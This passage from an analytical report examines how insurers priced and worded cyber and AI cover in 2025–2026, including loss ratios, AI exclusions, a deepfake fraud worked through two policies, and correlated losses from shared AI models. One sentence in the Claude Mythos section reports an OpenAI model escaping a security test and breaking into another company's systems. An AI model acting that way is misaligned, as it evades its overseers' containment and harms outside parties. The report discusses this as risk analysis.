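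The doubling was not universal among insurers. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) found that the average severity of its cyber claims fell by more than half in the first six months of 2025, and that claims above €1 million became about 30 percent less common. Resilience's average loss also fell during the year. Aon's clients may have had worse luck or different insurance.

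Aon counted 45 percent fewer ransomware incidents worldwide in the fourth quarter of 2025 than in the third, and 31 percent fewer than a year earlier. Insurers can still pay more when incidents fall if each one costs more. If the whole year had seen 31 percent fewer incidents at Aon's higher average cost, total ransomware costs would have risen by about 31 percent. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and Aon does not say how much of the change in frequency or average cost involved AI.

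### Why premiums fell

Cyber insurance became cheaper throughout this period. Aon's clients in North America paid 4 to 7 percent less on average in 2025. In Canada, prices for primary policies, the first layer of coverage, fell by 20 percent in the fourth quarter.

Aon's chapter on the market describes ten straight quarters of price decreases, ending with a 7 percent fall in early 2025. The New Zealand press release misreported these as ten quarters of increases followed by a 7 percent fall. It presented the fall as good news for local companies, although the 7 percent figure appears to come from Aon's data on US clients.

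Premiums can fall while warnings grow because insurers compete on price. US cyber premiums rose by 61 percent in 2021 and 48 percent in 2022, according to the NAIC, and the business became very profitable. The profits attracted more insurers and more money from reinsurers. If an insurer now keeps its prices high out of concern about AI, it will lose clients to a rival that is less worried or has spare capital. Aon says existing insurers offered generous terms in early 2025 to avoid losing renewals.

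In *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, the credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings says that faster detection, stricter security requirements and insurers' withdrawal from unprofitable clients also helped keep the business profitable.

The loss ratio, which is losses as a share of premiums, shows how much room insurers have to cut prices. It was 48.9 percent for US cyber insurance in 2024, up from 40.7 percent in 2023, according to NAIC figures that Aon cites. Lower prices can raise the ratio even if the risk stays the same. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and has $48.9 million in losses. If it cuts every price by 5 percent and keeps the same clients and losses, its premiums fall to $95 million and its loss ratio rises to about 51.5 percent.

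If losses also rise by 10 percent, to $53.8 million, the ratio reaches 56.6 percent. With expenses of $30 million, the insurer still makes about $11 million before investment income. If prices instead fell by 20 percent, as in Canada, the insurer would lose almost $4 million with the same losses and expenses. Insurers can therefore afford several small price cuts, but a large one leaves them little protection against a bad year.

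Higher losses probably account for most of the rise in the US cyber loss ratio in 2024. Total premiums fell by 7 percent, which alone would have lifted the ratio only from 40.7 to about 43.8 percent. Among the 20 largest groups, loss ratios including defence costs ranged from 9 percent at Beazley to 96 percent at Starr, so one insurer may see plenty of room to cut premiums again while a competitor is already losing money.

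Falling premiums are therefore poor evidence that AI is harmless. They do suggest that insurers had not seen AI losses large enough to outweigh competition, though past claims may be a weak guide to future ones. Aon advises clients to buy higher limits while prices are low, but only about 19 percent of its US cyber clients did so in 2025. Aon's report puts the previous year's figure at 21 percent in one chapter and 25 percent in another.

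### Prices in 2026

Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber rate drops slowing down in Q1 2026, says Aon* (2026) reported in May that the price cuts had begun to get smaller. US prices were close to flat in the first quarter, according to S&P Global. A UK specialist at Marsh, another large broker, put the average British reduction at 7 percent. Mid-sized British companies got larger cuts of 12 percent.

In August, Aon still described competitive pricing and ample capacity in its overview of commercial insurance, according to Mixides (2026), in *Buyers benefit from strong capacity while insurers tighten risk selection, Aon reports*. The clearest signs of cyber prices in the second half of the year come from other companies. Howden Re, a reinsurance broker, found in its outlook *Cyber's next phase starts here* (2026) that prices were still falling but more slowly. The insurer Zurich also reported in November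 that its cyber price reductions were easing, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Zurich posts record P&C premiums as rates signal a turning point*.

Zurich's recent purchase of Beazley could strengthen this trend, because it leaves buyers with one fewer large insurer. S&P Global Ratings thinks gradual price increases are most likely. If competition keeps prices too low instead, S&P expects losses and expenses to exceed premiums within a year or two, after which insurers would raise prices sharply and offer less cover.

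## Policy wording and the risk of simultaneous losses

Insurers can respond to AI by changing what a policy covers as well as what it costs. By late 2026, many had permission to exclude AI losses from general liability and other business policies, while several cyber insurers had added cover for such losses. Most insurers had changed nothing, which left the outcome of many claims uncertain. Insurers also fear that one faulty AI system could harm thousands of policyholders at once.

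### Exclusions, endorsements and separate AI policies

*AI Risk 2026* describes how some insurers are adding endorsements that exclude AI losses or are presented as mere clarifications of the policy. Aon warns that a clarification can quietly remove cover the client had before. In July 2025, Kalinich gave the US senators examples of policies that limit cover for AI. Some E&O policies exclude claims over decisions made "solely or materially" by an algorithm. Cyber policies may exclude the unauthorised use of training data unless the company can show consent. Media liability policies, which cover claims such as defamation, are starting to restrict cover for content produced entirely by generative AI.

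Small differences in these clauses matter. If software scores a loan applicant and an employee signs the refusal, the algorithm did not "solely" make the decision, but it probably did "materially". The training-data clause mainly affects companies that build AI. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 60 percent of the 249 generative AI lawsuits examined by the research organisation RAND concerned intellectual property or model training. However, 84 percent of 713 publicly reported incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes, so an ordinary company has more reason to check its fraud cover than the training-data clause.

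Other insurers use endorsements to cover AI risks explicitly. The cyber insurer Coalition added one in March 2024 for AI-related security failures and fraudulent transfer instructions, including deepfakes. AXA XL added cover that October for corrupted training data and breaches of the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. QBE covers fines under the Act up to 2.5 percent of the policy limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. That is $125,000 on a $5 million policy, while the largest fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

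A few insurers sell separate AI policies. Munich Re agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the client and pays if the AI system misses it. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. Kalinich's testimony suggests these limits are too low for larger clients. These policies can cover losses that involve no attack. In a scenario from the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, a chatbot promises customers warranties that the company never approved. Nobody has broken into a system, so the loss falls outside the usual terms of a cyber policy, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*.

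### A deepfake fraud under two policies

Suppose a company loses $25 million in a fraud like Arup's. Its crime policy has a limit of $10 million and a $1 million sublimit for social engineering. Its cyber policy has a limit of $20 million and a $250,000 sublimit for the same kind of loss. Leaving retentions aside, the result depends on how the crime policy defines the theft:

| Reading of the crime policy | Crime policy pays | Cyber policy pays | Company bears |
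|---|---|---|---|
| The transfers were theft by fraudulent instruction | $10 million | $250,000 | $14.75 million |
| The employee sent the money voluntarily, so the sublimit applies | $1 million | $250,000 | $23.75 million |
| A fake video call is not an "instruction" at all | nothing | $250,000 | $24.75 million |

The employee intended to make the transfers, but only because of a deception. Rosanes says in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that insurers and clients would probably dispute whether such payments were voluntary or fraudulent. In *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, Chubb tells buyers to check whether AI-generated output counts as an "instruction" under a crime policy. If the policy defines an instruction as a written message, a spoken order from someone impersonating the chief financial officer may not qualify.

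The cyber policy's full $20 million would be hard to claim, because that cover usually requires a security failure and Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems. If the fraudsters had taken over the real CFO's email account, Arup would have a better argument, although the insurer could still apply the sublimit.

Two other clauses could change the total. The Arup employee made 15 transfers, and a sublimit that applies to each loss is worth far more if every transfer counts as a separate loss, so insurers often treat related acts as one. Each policy may also say that it pays only after any other insurance has paid, which can leave the company waiting while two insurers argue.

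None of these questions depends on AI, and a skilled impersonator on the telephone would raise most of them. AI matters when a clause mentions it. An endorsement like Coalition's would help establish that a deepfake can be a fraudulent instruction. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a crime policy contained those words, the insurer could refuse to pay because the criminals had used AI. For most buyers, though, raising the social engineering sublimit would probably help more than adding a clause about deepfakes.

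### How far insurers have excluded AI

Aon says in *AI Risk 2026* that the market is "not responding with broad exclusions or sharp retrenchment". The main evidence against this is in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It cites a news report that US state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

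The 80 percent is a share of requests, so it does not mean that 80 percent of policies exclude AI. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG, for example, told regulators it had no plans to use the exclusion it had requested.

RAND's study of policy filings, published in September 2026, sorts insurers into those that exclude AI, those that cover it and those that don't mention it. Hinton reports that the last group is the largest, although RAND identified it by elimination. The filings come from the "admitted" market, where state regulators review policy forms, so insurers outside that market may behave differently. RAND concludes that when a policy doesn't mention AI, cover remains possible but disputes are more likely.

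RAND also describes optional exclusions written by ISO, which produces standard policy forms for American insurers. They took effect in January 2026 and apply to bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. More than 80 percent of US property and casualty policies use ISO forms of some kind, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these exclusions.

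Those are general liability losses, so the ISO exclusions don't affect cyber policies. Berkley's exclusion is much broader and would affect claims against directors who exaggerated their company's use of AI. According to Rosanes, the broker Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers moved from not mentioning AI in their policies to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions. Cyber insurers have been more generous, as the endorsements from Coalition and AXA XL show. But some are moving to cap AI losses, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

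CSIS also reproduces a table, adapted from Aon's work, that compares 14 types of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". This count overstates any withdrawal of cover by insurers, because no kind of policy covers every risk. A cyber policy's exclusion of physical injuries, for example, does not mean that the insurer used to cover them. CSIS says that people in the industry generally agree that most existing policies cover AI.

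Aon's statement is therefore fair for cyber insurance but too reassuring for other lines, where insurers have prepared broad exclusions and may start using them at renewal. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for autonomous AI agents. Marsh, Aon's largest rival, shares the concern. Its chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that a broad AI exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

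### What underwriters ask about AI

Aon says underwriters increasingly expect a company to document how it tests its models, oversees its AI suppliers, protects its data from leaks and manipulation, and plans for AI failures. Kalinich told the senators that AI endorsements typically cost extra and that the price depends on controls such as audit trails and checks for bias. Insurers offer broader terms to companies with strong controls, which in Kalinich's view creates a "virtuous cycle" of better governance and easier access to insurance.

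In July 2026 Aon launched the AI Risk Diagnostic, which assesses gaps in a company's AI governance. *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that companies without documented oversight of AI were being denied cover at the time. The tool could help a client find missing controls before an underwriter does. Like CyQu, it also gives Aon a chance to sell advice and insurance.

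Underwriting may lag behind these expectations. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 participants and found that insurers collected little data on clients' use of AI. Some have since improved. Beazley, for example, now asks structured questions about AI governance. But a questionnaire can show that a company has an AI policy without showing whether employees follow it.

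Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for the virtuous cycle. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements remained shallow and inconsistently enforced. The same could happen with AI, especially in a soft market, where an insurer that asks too many questions may lose clients to one that asks fewer.

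### Why correlated losses defeat pooling

According to Tom's Hardware, Kalinich told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss caused by a faulty AI agent at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that turned into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

The difference comes from the way insurers pool risk. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss a year. It expects ten losses totaling $10 million, and collects $15 million by charging $15,000 per policy. Ignoring expenses, those premiums and a $5 million reserve would cover 20 losses. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is less than 1 in 500.

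Suppose instead that all 1,000 companies depend on the same AI model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of a failure that costs each of them $1 million. The average annual loss is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion, or nearly 67 years of premiums, in the other. Selling more policies makes the first insurer's results steadier, but it only increases the second insurer's loss when the model fails. Even a failure that harmed just a tenth of the companies would cost almost seven times a year's premiums.

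Insurers are also cautious about covering AI developers. OpenAI reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, with Aon as its broker, but Kalinich has said that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for such companies. Insurers will not necessarily sell one developer $500 million of cover just because the market could absorb a loss of that size. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

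Kalinich also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an AIUC report that estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent policies. It also describes a severe event with about $100 billion in direct losses, but gives no probability for it, and AIUC would benefit if companies bought specialist AI cover. The figure for silent policies is more useful because it fits RAND's finding. If insurers have not priced a risk or counted how many clients share it, they may not discover that the losses are correlated until the claims arrive.

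### Claude Mythos and the value of past claims

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected technology companies early access so that they could repair their products first. Insurance Times reported that some people praised this caution and others suspected a marketing stunt. Tristan Fletcher, who runs an insurance technology company, thought both views were partly right but noted that banks and regulators were taking the model seriously.

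Kus used the announcement to question how insurers set prices. Insurers use past claims to estimate how often attacks will happen, sell 12-month policies, and expect to have time to observe a change and respond. Kus argued that AI has cut the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it "from months to minutes", so past frequency no longer predicts future frequency. Kus also expected other developers to match Mythos within months and doubted that all of them would show the same restraint.

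Data from the security company VulnCheck gives this argument some support. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been newly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with roughly 700 or fewer the year before.

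Twice as many exploited flaws need not mean twice as many claims, because a flaw may affect thousands of companies or hardly any. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re has more direct evidence on speed. CSIS reports that the broker found the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Ten hours is longer than Kus's "minutes", but still too short for an insurer with annual policies to change its prices.

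Claims had not yet confirmed the warning by mid-2026. According to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026), Resilience treated two incidents as warning signs rather than current causes of loss: a ransomware operation that reportedly ran without a human operator, and an OpenAI model that escaped a security test and broke into another company's systems. Past claims also remain useful for estimating the cost of a week's outage or a stolen database. Kus's criticism applies mainly to estimates of how often such losses will occur, where it is persuasive.

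### Disagreement over the largest losses

Søren Stryger, Aon's chief broking officer in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, is more confident than Kalinich or Kus. In Aon's 2026 market report, he calls the cyber market "large and mature enough to capture any single event". Aon gives no loss estimate to support this, and according to the same report, insurers still struggle to underwrite systemic events. Stryger also mentions that some losses were uninsured because the victims had not bought cover. Low demand for insurance protects insurers from a catastrophe, but victims without cover must pay for their own losses.

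At a 2025 conference of actuaries, specialists from Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker owned by Marsh, argued that AI alone does not create new "single points of failure", meaning shared technologies whose breakdown would disrupt many companies. Two leading catastrophe modelling firms, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed that companies did not yet depend on AI widely or heavily enough to create one, according to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*. They expected AI to make ordinary attacks more frequent and more severe. One speaker conceded that an attacker who goes from 10 attacks a week to 100 "could start to look like an aggregation".

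That was a reasonable view in 2025, but it predates Mythos and another year of rapid adoption. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk* has since described six families of AI events, and it treats AI as more than an extension of cyber risk. In November 2026, the insurer Zurich warned that AI systems that look independent may share hidden weaknesses (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). If so, an insurer could not protect itself simply by choosing clients that use different AI suppliers.

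Guy Carpenter's argument also leaves out losses that involve no technical failure. RAND describes a "legal shock", in which a court ruling suddenly makes a common use of AI unlawful and exposes many companies to claims. Those claims would fall largely on liability policies, and a cyber catastrophe model based on shared outages could miss them.

Aon itself has moved closer to Kalinich's position. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 13 November 2026) reports the company's warning that growing reliance on AI could create new systemic risks, including from failures at major technology providers.

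Some insurers already limit that exposure through policy wording. Chubb has agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excludes "widespread" ones that could affect many clients at once. A company with such a policy may therefore lose cover for a failure of its own AI system if the same failure affects many other clients. CSIS proposes that the US government pay for catastrophic AI losses above a set level, as it agreed to do for terrorism after insurers restricted cover following the September 2001 attacks.
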